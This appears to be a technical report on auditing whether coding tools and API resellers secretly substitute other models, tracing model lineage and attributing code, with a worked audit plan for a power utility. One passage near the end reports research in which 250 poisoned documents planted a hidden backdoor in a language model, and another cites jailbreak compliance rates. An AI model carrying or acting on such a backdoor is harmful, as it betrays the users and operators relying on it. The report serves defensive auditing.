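Requiring identical answers is also too strict, because honest hosts run the same weights on different chips and software, which can change the answers. Cai and colleagues switched off random word choice and sent 100 prompts to several hosts and to local copies of the same models. The hosts' outputs never matched the local ones exactly. Some hosts also quantize a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to recognise quantized copies, but these did no better than chance, though earlier research they cite distinguished different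 models with about 98 percent accuracy. The utility should therefore find it much easier to detect a switch from Claude to GLM than a switch to a quantized copy of the same model.

### Four tests

The rank-based uniformity test from Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compares each answer from the endpoint with many answers from a local copy of the claimed model:

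1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint, once each, and runs each prompt 100 times on the local copy.
2. The local model scores every answer by how surprising its words are. At each position it ranks all the words it could have used, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the words in the answer.
3. For each prompt, the auditor finds where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores. A score higher than 30 of them gives r = 0.3, with ties broken at random.
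4. If the models are the same, the 100 values of r should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor sorts them and measures the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic, ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ[(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]², where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. A large ω² leads the auditor to reject H₀.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests rerouted to another model from none to all, and averaged the test's detection rate over that range. On coding prompts, the average was 0.59 for a copy of Llama quantized to 4 bits, but only 0.14 for a similar copy of Gemma. For 8-bit copies it was below 0.1, little better than the 0.05 that false alarms alone would produce. The test was better at detecting completely different models.

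The test's prompts look like normal work, so a supplier would find them hard to recognise. But the test needs the model's weights, which rules out Claude and GPT models. It also needs 10,000 answers generated locally, which is manageable for the small models in the experiments, but not for Kimi K3 unless the auditor can use a cluster.

KBF, which Fang and colleagues first published in May 2026, needs only the developer's official service. It uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of an obscure chemical. The auditor asks the reference model for many such facts and keeps the questions it answers consistently, even if the answers are wrong. Consistent mistakes are particularly useful because other models are unlikely to repeat them. The auditor then repeats these questions to measure how often the reference model's answers change, and finally asks the suspect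 endpoint the same questions.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the set had 224 questions, and the model contradicted its earlier answers on 1.3 percent of them. Because so small a count could be low by chance, KBF uses the 99 percent upper confidence limit, about 4.4 percent, as the highest plausible rate for an endpoint that really serves Sonnet. With that limit, KBF flags an endpoint at about 16 disagreements, or 7 percent. On two of six resale platforms, the model sold as Sonnet disagreed on 13.4 and 43.8 percent of the questions.

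Across 16 commercial endpoints, KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price tier or a cheaper one. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest endpoints or in 28 further tests in September, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7 percent. Preparing questions for six leading models cost $7.07, and a single audit cost at most $0.67.

The 155 pairs exclude 85 substitutions by a more expensive model, since a dishonest reseller would have little reason to make them. KBF missed 13 of these 85, including ten in which a stronger model replaced GPT-4.1-nano. These cases also matter to an auditor looking for Chinese models, because a configuration mistake can send requests to a more expensive model.

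IRIS, from July 2026, prompts a model for random digits or strings. Models are bad at generating random output, and each is biased in its own way. Zhang and colleagues collect such answers from the claimed model and its likely substitutes, then train a classifier on features such as how often each digit appears and which digits tend to follow which. The classifier marks an answer as suspicious if it looks unusual for the claimed model.

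The method can also estimate the share of requests rerouted to a substitute model. If α is the rate of suspicious answers from the claimed model, q the rate from the substitute and f the rate observed at the endpoint, the rerouted share is roughly (f − α)/(q − α). For example, if 5 percent of the claimed model's answers and 65 percent of the substitute's look suspicious, and the auditor finds 16 suspicious answers among 80 (20 percent), the estimate is 0.15/0.60, or 25 percent.

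In simulations with real answers from 17 models, IRIS used 80 requests and detected rerouting in 85 percent of cases when 30 percent of requests were rerouted, with a false alarm rate of 1.7 percent. That detection rate covers only 218 of the 272 pairs of models, because Zhang and colleagues left out 54 pairs that were too hard to separate, many of them closely related models. If IRIS had missed the rerouting in all 54, its overall detection rate would have been 68 percent.

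Fang and colleagues ran the published IRIS code and got false alarms in 4 of 16 tests of honest endpoints. They were promoting a rival method, but IRIS's own results give some reason to expect false alarms. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same open-weight model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to quantization and software differences. An IRIS alarm may therefore mean only that the reference and suspect endpoints have different hosts.

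*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SUMMARK, the October 2026 method, which checks the short summary of a model's reasoning that some services show beside an answer. An auditor uses a secret key to assign each approved model about 30 percent of the vocabulary, and a small add-on makes the model favour those words in its summaries. The auditor later counts them and compares the total with the normal count for the claimed model.

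SUMMARK detected an average of 97.5 to 100 percent of substitutions, depending on the subject, with false alarms held to 1 percent. On programming tasks, it detected all of them. The main experiments used four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind most coding tools. Preparing each model took 5,000 examples and one graphics card. A supplier has to install the add-on in advance, so a company alone cannot run this check on Copilot. The check covers the summary but not the code, so a supplier could use the approved model for the summaries and another for the code.

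| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests per audit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based uniformity | The claimed model's weights | 100 | Unusable for closed models |
| KBF | The developer's official service | About 10 to 70, with ten questions each | The questions look out of place in a coding tool |
| IRIS | Answers from the claimed model and likely substitutes | 64 to 80 | Can raise the alarm over a change of host |
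| SUMMARK | The supplier's cooperation | One | Verifies the summary, not the code |

For most companies, KBF is probably the best starting point. It works for closed models, costs little, and flagged none of nine quantized copies, so a flag is more likely to mean a different model. A company that also wants to detect quantization needs a more sensitive test.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

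A gateway may send just a small share of requests to another model, for example when the usual one is overloaded. If that share is 5 percent, each request has a 95 percent chance of reaching the promised model, and the chance that all n requests do is 0.95ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance that at least one goes elsewhere, 0.95ⁿ must be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The auditor therefore needs at least 59 requests. With that many, the other model will probably answer at least one, but the auditor may not notice. If the auditor recognises a share q of that model's answers, the 0.95 in the formula becomes 1 − 0.05q.

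| Share of requests rerouted | Requests needed for one to reach the other model | Requests needed if the auditor recognises half its answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 19 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The last column assumes that the promised model never gives a suspicious answer. If the auditor raises an alarm at a single suspicious answer among 119, fewer than about one in 2,400 of the promised model's answers can look suspicious if the false-alarm rate is to stay below 5 percent. Confirming a rate that low would take about 7,000 answers from the reference model, none of them suspicious. If 2 percent of the promised model's answers look suspicious, the auditor has to compare rates instead. If 5 percent of requests are rerouted to a substitute and half of the substitute's answers are recognisable, the suspicious share rises only from 2 to 4.4 percent, and detecting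 that increase reliably takes about 600 requests.

One analysis measured how well IRIS's scores ranked honest endpoints against those with 5 percent rerouting. For a typical pair of models, IRIS separated the two after about 64 requests, close to the minimum of 59. The version for actual audits uses a threshold fixed in advance, and halving the rerouted share roughly quadruples the number of requests it needs. KBF is also less effective when the share is small. In simulations with two rounds of questions, it needed a rerouted share of 15 to 55 percent, depending on the models, to detect the switch 95 percent of the time.

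All these figures hold only if the gateway routes each request independently. If it uses one model for a whole session, 59 requests in that session count as one observation. The auditor should spread requests across sessions, days and times of day, including busy hours, when a fallback is most likely.

Besides mixing models, a dishonest supplier can recognise test prompts and send only those to the promised model, or withhold information that helps with testing, such as word probabilities. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to customers works reliably against a determined supplier. They see more promise in trusted hardware, chips that can certify which software and weights they are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this slowed the service by less than 3 percent, but the host has to offer it and the customer has to trust the chip's maker. For a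 utility that mainly wants to find undisclosed fallbacks and mistakes, the ordinary tests are inexpensive and still worth running.

### Whether a model descends from a Chinese one

Whether a customer received the promised model is a separate question from whether that model descends from a Chinese one. A customer who received Composer 2 in March 2026 got the promised model, which descended from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. If a supplier secretly replaces a new Claude model with an older one, the customer does not get the promised model, but no Chinese model is involved.

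The tests described so far can't show whether one model descends from another, because they are sensitive to small changes. The rank-based test detected further training on just 500 examples. Composer 2 would almost certainly fail a comparison with Kimi K2.5, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the two were unrelated. A test of lineage has to measure a trait that survives further training.

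The model's weights provide the best evidence. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports a score that separated retrained, pruned and quantized descendants from independently trained models, though the score doesn't show which of two related models came first. The similarity can survive a lot of further training. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) reports that patterns in the weights of Nvidia's Nemotron remained almost identical to those of its base, Meta's Llama 3.1.

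*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that earlier fingerprints mostly tracked how similar the models' training texts were. They could therefore fail when a model was trained further on a new kind of text such as source code, as Anysphere did first with Kimi. The paper's own fingerprint still identified the right base model. But all these methods need the model's weights, so they cannot be used on Copilot or Cursor.

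Outsiders can sometimes see traces of a model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Developers who retrain a model usually keep its tokenizer. If two endpoints use the same tokenizer and each adds a fixed hidden prompt, their token counts should differ by the same amount for every text.

Xi used this method on Ox Alpha, a model that an anonymous supplier released on the gateway OpenRouter on August 20, 2026. Ox Alpha's token count was always 75 higher than that of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, for short and long texts in English and Chinese. Three unrelated models, including Kimi K3, also differed by a nearly constant amount on short texts, but not on long ones. The constant 75-token difference and Ox Alpha's published specifications suggested that it belonged to the GLM-5.3 line. Three days after Xi's measurements, Zhipu revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash.

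Comparing token counts is less reliable than one success suggests. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) set a threshold that correctly sorted 12 pairs of models by whether they came from the same family, then applied it to 12 new pairs. Six of those were unusable because of rate limits and missing token counts. Among the other six, the method identified only two of the four same-family pairs, missing a Qwen pair and a DeepSeek pair. A mismatch therefore doesn't rule out a Chinese base. Developers can also adopt a published tokenizer for a model they train from scratch, so a match doesn't prove one.

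Shared mistakes can reveal that one model was derived from another. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) selects multiple-choice questions that a possible base model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, then checks whether the suspect model chooses the same wrong options. On 40 such questions, a retrained version of Qwen2.5 gave the same answer as its base 39 times, while a separately trained Qwen3 model did so 10 times. Across 770 pairs of models, the method recognised 87.8 percent of the related pairs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It requires the base model's word probabilities, which an auditor can get for Kimi or Qwen by running the model, but it needs only text from the suspect.

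This is the most practical lineage test for a product like Composer, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the benchmark used public models, many of which receive far less further training than Composer 2, and more training gives inherited mistakes more chance to disappear. Second, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as unrelated although both come from Alibaba, so the auditor has to test each possible Chinese base separately. With 50 candidates and a 1 percent false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false match is about 40 percent if the errors are independent.

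*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many existing methods choose the most similar candidate without a statistical guarantee. If every candidate is Chinese, the closest match will be Chinese even when the model being tested is American. The list of candidates should therefore include American and European models, and the auditor must be allowed to conclude that none of them fits.

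Even a sound ranking of candidates may not identify a model's exact base. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared four models that DeepSeek had built on Alibaba's Qwen with 33 candidates. The true base ranked first for one model and second, behind a close relative, for the other three. These results are precise enough to establish a connection to Qwen, but not to fill in the base model's version in an AI bill of materials.

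A model distilled from another model's answers is harder to trace. *Training Leaves Traces* treats distilled models as unrelated because they don't inherit the original model's weights. By this report's definition, an American model distilled from DeepSeek isn't Chinese, though it could have learned some of DeepSeek's coding habits.

If a supplier cooperates, the auditor can ask for the probabilities a model assigns to given answers, as well as the text. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) compares these probabilities across models, without using their weights, and can indicate which model is the parent. The paper suggests using this method to check a contractor hired to retrain a model. For Composer 2, the identifier in Cursor's traffic was much simpler evidence than any of these tests.

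### Testing through a coding tool

Coding tools make these methods harder to use because the auditor can't send a bare question to the model. The tool's instructions and the project's files change the probabilities of the answers. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the rank-based test readily detected hidden system prompts, so it could flag a coding tool that uses the model it claims to use. The difference in token counts is no longer constant if the tool adds different files to each request.

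KBF seems less sensitive to this. Fang and colleagues tested it through three agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, and got no false alarms in four configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differed from its reference on 0.45 percent of questions in Claude Code, while the rate in OpenClaw was near 5 percent for both models tested. These trials used the correct models, so they don't show how often KBF would detect a substitute through an agent.

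Where possible, the auditor should run the reference through the same tool. For the engineer's laptop, the auditor would run two copies of the same version of Claude Code in an empty folder, one pointing to Z.ai and the other to a trusted copy of GLM-5.2. Both models would then receive nearly the same hidden instructions.

Agents can also spoil a test by using tools to answer. An agent with web access may look up a boiling point instead of recalling it, and one with a terminal may run a program to produce random digits. The auditor should switch off these tools and check the transcript to confirm that the agent didn't use them.

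One task can involve several models, and an automatic mode may send easy questions to a cheaper one. A chemistry quiz might therefore test a model that never works on the relay software. The auditor should select a specific model if the tool allows it, and otherwise use prompts that resemble the real work. Code completion needs its own test because it usually has no chat box. An unfinished comment about a chemical's boiling point might work as a KBF question, but the auditor would have to recalibrate the questions in that form.

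References also go out of date. Fang and colleagues repeated their questions after 179 days, and GLM-5's disagreement with its own earlier answers had risen from 4.2 to 16.5 percent. An auditor using the old reference could have accused an honest host, so it is safer to retest the reference on the day of the audit. Retesting can't verify earlier answers, however. If Z.ai passes a test in December, the auditor can record "consistent with GLM-5.2" and the date, but the test can't establish which model answered the engineer in November.

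## Tracing existing code to a tool or model

Suppose the auditor has established that Claude Code on the engineer's laptop sent her requests to Zhipu in November. The repositories she worked on contain hundreds of changes from that month, and the utility wants to know which ones a GLM model wrote. A good answer depends on whether a program recorded the model at the time. Without such a record, the auditor can look for patterns typical of an agent in the description of a change, or patterns typical of a model in the code, but these rarely establish who or what wrote a particular file.

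### Records that tools leave behind

Git, the system most companies use to track changes to their code, stores each change as a commit with an author, a committer, dates and a message. The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line. But according to GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026), the author and committer fields are only text from the developer's side, so anyone who can write to the repository can enter any name.

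Some agents leave identifying marks on their pull requests. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) describes how these marks are used to recognise agents in AIDev, a public collection of pull requests. Copilot and Cognition's Devin open pull requests from their own accounts. Cursor's agent appears as the committer `cursoragent` in 92.5 percent of its pull requests. Claude Code uses the developer's account but adds the lines "Generated with Claude Code" and "Co-Authored-By: Claude", which the user can turn off with one setting. Some teams also label pull requests as AI-assisted, but GitHub stores those labels outside the Git repository, so a company that copies only the repository to another service loses them.

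These marks name the tool. Even "Co-Authored-By: Claude" identifies Claude Code and not the model behind it.

An agent's session log is better evidence because it links edits to a model name. If an edit in a November transcript matches a commit in `relay-settings`, the auditor can connect the code to that model name, as long as the transcript still exists and no gateway changed the name.

In August 2026 GitHub began letting some VS Code users switch models between turns of a Copilot session, and industry observers pointed out that Copilot kept no record of which model had contributed to which code. GitHub does not appear to have changed this by early December. The closest development is the October preview, which records the authenticated account that pushed each commit to GitHub. An auditor can use that record to decide whose laptop to examine, but not to identify the model. In November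 GitHub (2026) added Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon to Copilot, further increasing the number of models that could have contributed.

### Formats for recording authorship

The simplest proposal is to write the model's name in the commit message. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (spinellis.gr, 2026) suggests separate lines for `AI-Tool` and `AI-Model`, for example OpenAI Codex and gpt-5.5. This avoids the confusion between tool and model that Claude Code's co-author line can cause. But a commit may contain the work of several models, and the message doesn't show which lines each one wrote.

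Cursor's *Agent Trace*, a draft format from January 2026, labels ranges of lines by contributor (human, AI, mixed or unknown) and can link each range to the conversation that produced it. To look up a line, an auditor runs `git blame` to find the commit, opens the trace for that commit and finds the range containing the line. An optional hash of the range's contents helps find code that has since moved.

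Agent Trace makes the names of the model and the tool optional, so a valid record can show only that AI wrote lines 1 to 50. It also has no dedicated field for a base model, so a complete record of code from Composer 2 could omit Kimi, its base model. Cursor leaves others to decide where to store the records and what to do when developers merge or rewrite commits. Links to conversations may also stop working, because an auditor can open one only while the supplier keeps the conversation and grants access. Cognition (2026) notes that every company in the industry has developed its own kind of address for a conversation. In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported early interest from teams and rated the format as something to assess.

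Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, records which lines change each time a supported agent edits a file, along with the agent, model and session. When the developer commits the work, the extension stores this information in a Git note, which is attached to the commit without changing the commit message. Git ties each note to one commit's identifier. Combining or rebasing commits creates new identifiers, so the extension has to copy the notes to the new commits.

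This copying can go wrong. Git AI reports that several teams had notes dropped or assigned to the wrong author after combining commits or merging work from copies of a repository, and that it has fixed those cases. Its current documentation still lists gaps, including files moved with `git mv`. An older version warned that copied and pasted code lost its attribution, and that a code formatter could cause AI-written lines to be labeled as human-written. Most of these failures make AI code look human-written, so an auditor shouldn't treat an unmarked line as proof that a person wrote it.

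| Record | Names the tool? | Names the model? | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author line | Yes | Not reliably | A setting, or a developer who edits the message |
| Agent's own account | Yes | No | The developer submits the work from her own account |
| Pull-request label | Sometimes | Rarely | The company moves the repository without its pull requests |
| Session log | Yes | Usually, as the service reported it | Automatic deletion, or a replaced laptop |
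| `AI-Tool` and `AI-Model` lines | Yes | Yes | Nobody fills them in |
| Agent Trace | Optional | Optional | Depends on where the company stores it |
| Git AI note | Yes | Yes | Moved files, some rewrites of history, or a computer without the extension |

An ordinary copy of a repository doesn't include its notes. The auditor has to fetch `refs/notes/ai` separately and then run `git log --show-notes=ai`. Work done before the company installed the extension will have no notes.

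### Recognising an agent by its habits

If no record survives, a classifier can compare a change with examples from known agents. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) trained one on 33,580 pull requests from Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The classifier used 41 features, such as the length of the description and the number of conditional statements, and had a reported F1 score of 97.2 percent.

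F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the classifier's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of an agent's pull requests that it finds. For Claude Code, precision was 82 percent and recall 57 percent:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.82 × 0.57 / (0.82 + 0.57) = 0.67

The headline figure is a weighted average in which each agent counts in proportion to its number of pull requests. Codex supplied 65 percent of them and was easy to recognise, while Claude Code supplied 1.4 percent. Macro F1 gives all five agents equal weight, and the January result on that measure comes to about 0.89. This measure is more useful to an auditor looking for a rarely used tool.

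AgenTag, which followed in August, used the same pull requests but first removed the agents' names, links and co-author lines. AIDev identifies Claude Code by its co-author line, so a classifier that can read that line has partly been given the answer. AgenTag reached a weighted F1 of 0.96 and a macro F1 of 0.84. In a version that used only text, removing these marks lowered Claude Code's F1 from 0.72 to 0.45 but barely affected the scores for Codex or Copilot. Ghaleb concludes that some agents are recognisable from patterns their users can't easily turn off. For example, 97 percent of Copilot's pull requests begin with a commit called "Initial plan".

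The January study had associated Codex with detailed commit messages of several lines. But after removing the marks, AgenTag found that Codex writes unusually short messages, and that the co-author lines had made other agents' one-line messages look longer.

The most important finding for code auditors is that most of the signal comes from descriptions and commit messages rather than code. On a more balanced sample, descriptions and commit messages alone gave a weighted F1 of 0.89. Adding measurements such as the number and size of the changed files raised it to 0.91, and adding the code didn't improve it further. Code alone scored 0.59. That is well above chance for five agents, and Ghaleb may have understated the code's value by using only the first 4,000 characters of added code. But all four ways of representing the code performed poorly. If a developer writes her own commit message,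 or a company keeps only the final files, auditors lose most of the evidence.

Identifying the agent also doesn't identify the model. Even a perfect classifier that attributed a change to Claude Code couldn't show whether Claude or GLM wrote it, and a change from Copilot could come from any model Copilot offers. So neither study shows that a Chinese model wrote a file. The studies also used public repositories, where developers' habits may differ from those in a utility's private repositories.

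AgenTag can also separate AI-written from human-written pull requests, with an F1 of 0.89, but some of its examples of human work involved AI. At least 334 of the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human, or 5 percent, disclose the use of AI. It is unknown how many others used AI without disclosing it.

### Recognising a model by its code

Other researchers have tried to identify the model directly, with good results on clean samples. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) used a classifier that told five models' C programs apart about 95 percent of the time. In *Code Fingerprints* (2026), Guo, Yang and colleagues asked DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT to solve the same programming puzzles in four languages. On puzzles it had not seen, their classifier had an average F1 of 93 percent for code without comments and 98 percent for code with them. Accuracy on uncommented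 Python fell to 70 percent when they trained the classifier only on the other three languages.

*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) used 50,000 server programs from 20 models to test whether classifiers could identify which model wrote each program. The best classifiers were right in 86 to 88 percent of cases. Automatically shortening all the variable names lowered the accuracy of one of them by only about two percentage points, which suggests that it relied mainly on the structure of the code.

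The classifier in these experiments can only choose among the models it was trained on, so it will attribute code from a person or an unfamiliar model to one of them. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with human code and 77 models from 11 families, some of them absent from the training examples. The best classifier had a macro F1 of 33 percent. It recognised 99.6 percent of human code and 81 percent of OpenAI's, but only 24 percent of Qwen's and 7 percent of DeepSeek's. A better detector is probably possible, because the team's main aim was to test its benchmark. Even so, an auditor looking for a newly released Chinese model has a task closer to this test than to the other experiments.

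None of these studies reports how accurately a classifier can name the model after a person has edited its code. The nearest result is for mixed code, most of it written by people and then rewritten or completed by a model. Orel and colleagues' best classifier correctly labelled 39 percent of these samples as mixed and mislabelled 58 percent as entirely AI-written. In that test, the classifier didn't have to name the model.

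Automatic clean-up can make it harder to tell which model wrote a piece of code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) removed comments and type annotations from short Python programs, renamed the local variables and standardised the layout. In three of their comparisons, between 26 and 33 percent of the paired answers became identical, so no method could have told them apart. One of the three compared Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next with MiMo-V2-Pro, from another Chinese developer. For most pairs of models, a classifier trained to choose between the two was right 58 to 83 percent of the time after this clean-up, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Tihanyi's longer programs were probably easier to attribute after renaming because they had more structure to recognise, whereas many commits are only a few lines long.

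Asking a chatbot who wrote the code is unreliable. When Barkhordar and Thapa showed one OpenAI model pairs of answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and a Gemini model, it correctly identified Claude's answer in 7.8 percent of cases. It could often tell the two styles apart but swapped the names.

A large body of code provides more evidence than a single file. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) tests whether a set of samples came from a suspect model, using the probabilities the model assigns to them. With about 2,000 samples, the method distinguished well between DeepSeek-Coder and other models. This could help a company that suspects a contractor of generating an entire product with one open-weight model. It wouldn't help much with the relay software, where people and several models may have worked on the same files.

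### How rare models produce false alarms

Suppose the utility has 10,000 changes, and 2 percent of them, or 200, came from the model it is looking for. Suppose also that its detector finds 90 percent of those changes and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest. This is what happens:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| From people or other models | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
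| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 474 flags, or 38 percent, are right. The other changes far outnumber the 200 the detector is looking for, so even a low error rate among them produces many false alarms. Finding all 200 would raise the share of correct flags only to 40 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 3 to 0.3 percent would raise it to about 86 percent.

A flagged change is still a reasonable place to start a review, because it is 19 times as likely as an average change to come from the model. But a flag is a poor reason to accuse a developer, especially since false alarms may fall mostly on one person whose style resembles the model's.

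The assumed detection rate is also optimistic. At the 7 percent that Orel and colleagues measured for DeepSeek, the detector would find 14 of the 200 changes. Overall accuracy can hide this failure, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 98 percent of all the changes correctly. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports a case where high accuracy hid an almost complete failure on the rarer models.

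Better information about dates can help more than a better detector. If the utility can establish from its other records that all 200 changes are among 2,000 made in a particular period, the same detector raises only 54 false alarms among those 2,000, and 77 percent of its flags are right.

### When nobody can recover the author

Code from Chinese models is often untraceable, as Booz Allen warned, but a reviewer can find and repair a missing access check without knowing which tool or model wrote the code. The utility should decide what to review based on how sensitive the code is and when the tool was in use.

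The auditor first lists the files that could cause harm, such as those that set the relays' trip thresholds, then uses settings files, network logs and licences to establish when the tool could have worked on them. This period should start before the earliest trace of the tool, unless other records rule out earlier use. It should also extend past the tool's removal, because a developer may commit code in December that the tool wrote in November.

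The `--since` and `--until` options of `git log` filter by committer date, which changes when a developer rewrites a commit, while the author date normally stays the same. The auditor should check both dates and, if they look odd, compare them with GitHub's record of when the commit arrived.

Every change to the sensitive files during that period then gets a full review, whether or not a detector flagged it. For the relay software, an engineer who didn't write the change should read it and test it with values at and beyond the permitted limits. If there are too many changes, the utility can start with those from people who had the tool, but this could miss changes made through a shared account or on a borrowed laptop. Code that can do little damage may need only an automatic scan.

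Code style can help auditors choose which checks to run. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) recommends scanning code that looks machine-written for passwords in the source and placeholder settings, and checking code copied from human sources for outdated defaults, such as old ways of storing passwords. Both checks take little effort, so auditors can run them on all the sensitive code instead of depending on the classifier.

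A successful review doesn't settle a contractual or legal question. If a contract forbids the use of DeepSeek, using even flawless code from DeepSeek breaches it. The auditor should record the author as unknown, list the dates and the tools that were available, and let the company's lawyers decide whether to tell the customer. For a small but important function, it may be cheaper to have an engineer rewrite it from the specification and record how she did it.

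## Scope and timing of an audit, with a worked example

Booz Allen tells owners and operators of critical infrastructure to "immediately identify and remove" Chinese and other untrusted AI models from development environments and from live systems with a model built in. It advises other companies to keep untrusted foreign models away from sensitive code unless an independent party has tested the model, a contract controls its use and the company monitors it continuously. To follow either recommendation, a company needs to know which models it has.

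### The dispute over removal by origin

Booz Allen argues that removal gets more expensive with time and, like the House committees, cites the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American carriers are still replacing. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an administrator can switch a gateway to another model in minutes, while a carrier has to send someone up a mast to replace equipment. But code of unknown origin builds up over time, so delay does the most harm at companies that keep no records of where their code came from. Booz Allen also calls a ban symmetrical, because OpenAI and Anthropic can't lawfully offer their services in mainland China. That argument is about trade and doesn't help a utility decide whether Kimi writes safe code.

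Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, shares the firm's worries about Chinese AI but argues that an outright ban would be unenforceable because dozens of sites offer copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. He adds that a ban broad enough to matter would also cover thousands of models built on Chinese ones by developers with no link to China's security services. He would instead set minimum security standards for every model that American cloud companies distribute, and let customers find out where a base model was trained and where their data goes. A stricter rule would bar federal contractors from using models that process data on servers accessible to foreign adversaries. Under that rule, a contractor could not use DeepSeek's own service but could use Kimi K3 hosted by Fireworks AI.

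The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, also prefers shared evaluation and security standards, though it accepts that the government may decline to buy particular products. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, 179 AI companies urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. An article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) takes a position in between. It treats the risks as real and calls for better evidence so that government and industry can manage them.

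Most of these arguments concern national policy, and some are weaker when applied to a single company. A utility can't stop strangers from downloading Qwen, but it controls its own gateway, laptops and contracts. Fedasiuk's point about derived models still applies, because a utility that bans Chinese models has to decide whether the ban covers Cursor's Composer 2.5, which an American company trained from Kimi.

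The two sides also need to agree on what a test can prove. Fedasiuk cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. A security team that doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find such a backdoor. If so, "independently tested" is less reassuring than it sounds, and a model's origin is one of the few other things a buyer can consider. But poisoned documents on the open web can also get into an American developer's training data, so an American origin doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors either.

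The government's evaluations don't settle the question. CNAS counts five reports on Chinese models from the Commerce Department's testing centre since January 2025, all of which found security weaknesses. In one result Fedasiuk cites, DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaking tricks, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. That is a good reason not to use R1 in a public chatbot, but we can infer little from it about the code R1 writes for an honest engineer.

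The main reason to use Chinese models is price. According to The Stack, when Kimi K2.7 Code arrived in Copilot, it was the cheapest option apart from the lightweight models and GitHub's Raptor mini. GitHub advertised K2.7's successor, Kimi K3, as having "frontier-level abilities" in agentic coding at a low price. For code that can cut off power, removing Chinese models is still a sensible precaution, since other capable models are available and the saving is small compared with the cost of reviewing the code again. For a recruitment website, the lower price may be a good enough reason to use them.

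### People, places and code

Suppose a power utility, smaller than the one in the earlier examples, has 120 developers and 40 contractors. Before it scans anything, it should write down whose work the audit covers, where that work happens and which code matters most.

The people in scope include the utility's own developers, its contractors and the suppliers whose code goes into its products. The utility can scan its developers' laptops fairly easily, but it needs permission to scan some contractors' laptops, and with suppliers it can rely only on the contract. Six suppliers contribute to its most sensitive software, so it sends each one written questions about the AI models they use.

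The audit covers workstations, build servers, cloud agents and the engineering stations that load software onto industrial control equipment. The utility in the example has 180 computers and workspaces to check: 120 staff laptops, 28 cloud workspaces for contractors, 12 computers that contractors own, 8 build servers and 12 engineering stations. The engineering stations have no internet connection, so somebody has to carry the inventory script to them. Cloud agents run on their suppliers' servers, so the auditor has to examine them through account records.

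The utility then ranks its 310 repositories by the harm that a flaw or a leak could cause:

| Rank | Possible harm | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of power, damaged equipment or misled control-room operators | 14 |
| B | Loss of a business service or exposure of protected data | 66 |
| C | Inconvenience | 230 |

Software that sends no commands can still belong in rank A. Before the blackout of August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working, and the operators didn't realise for more than an hour that they were missing warnings. A program that sorts alarms therefore belongs in rank A, as does one that opens circuit breakers.

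The auditor should start with the rank A repositories and work outward, mainly because tracing code is slow. At two days per repository, one auditor would need 28 working days for rank A and 620, or nearly three years, for all 310. By then most of the logs would be gone. The automatic scan should cover everyone's systems from the start, because scanning all 180 takes little more effort than scanning 50. It may also find a tool such as ZCode, which uploaded whole projects, on the laptop of someone who never works on rank A repositories.

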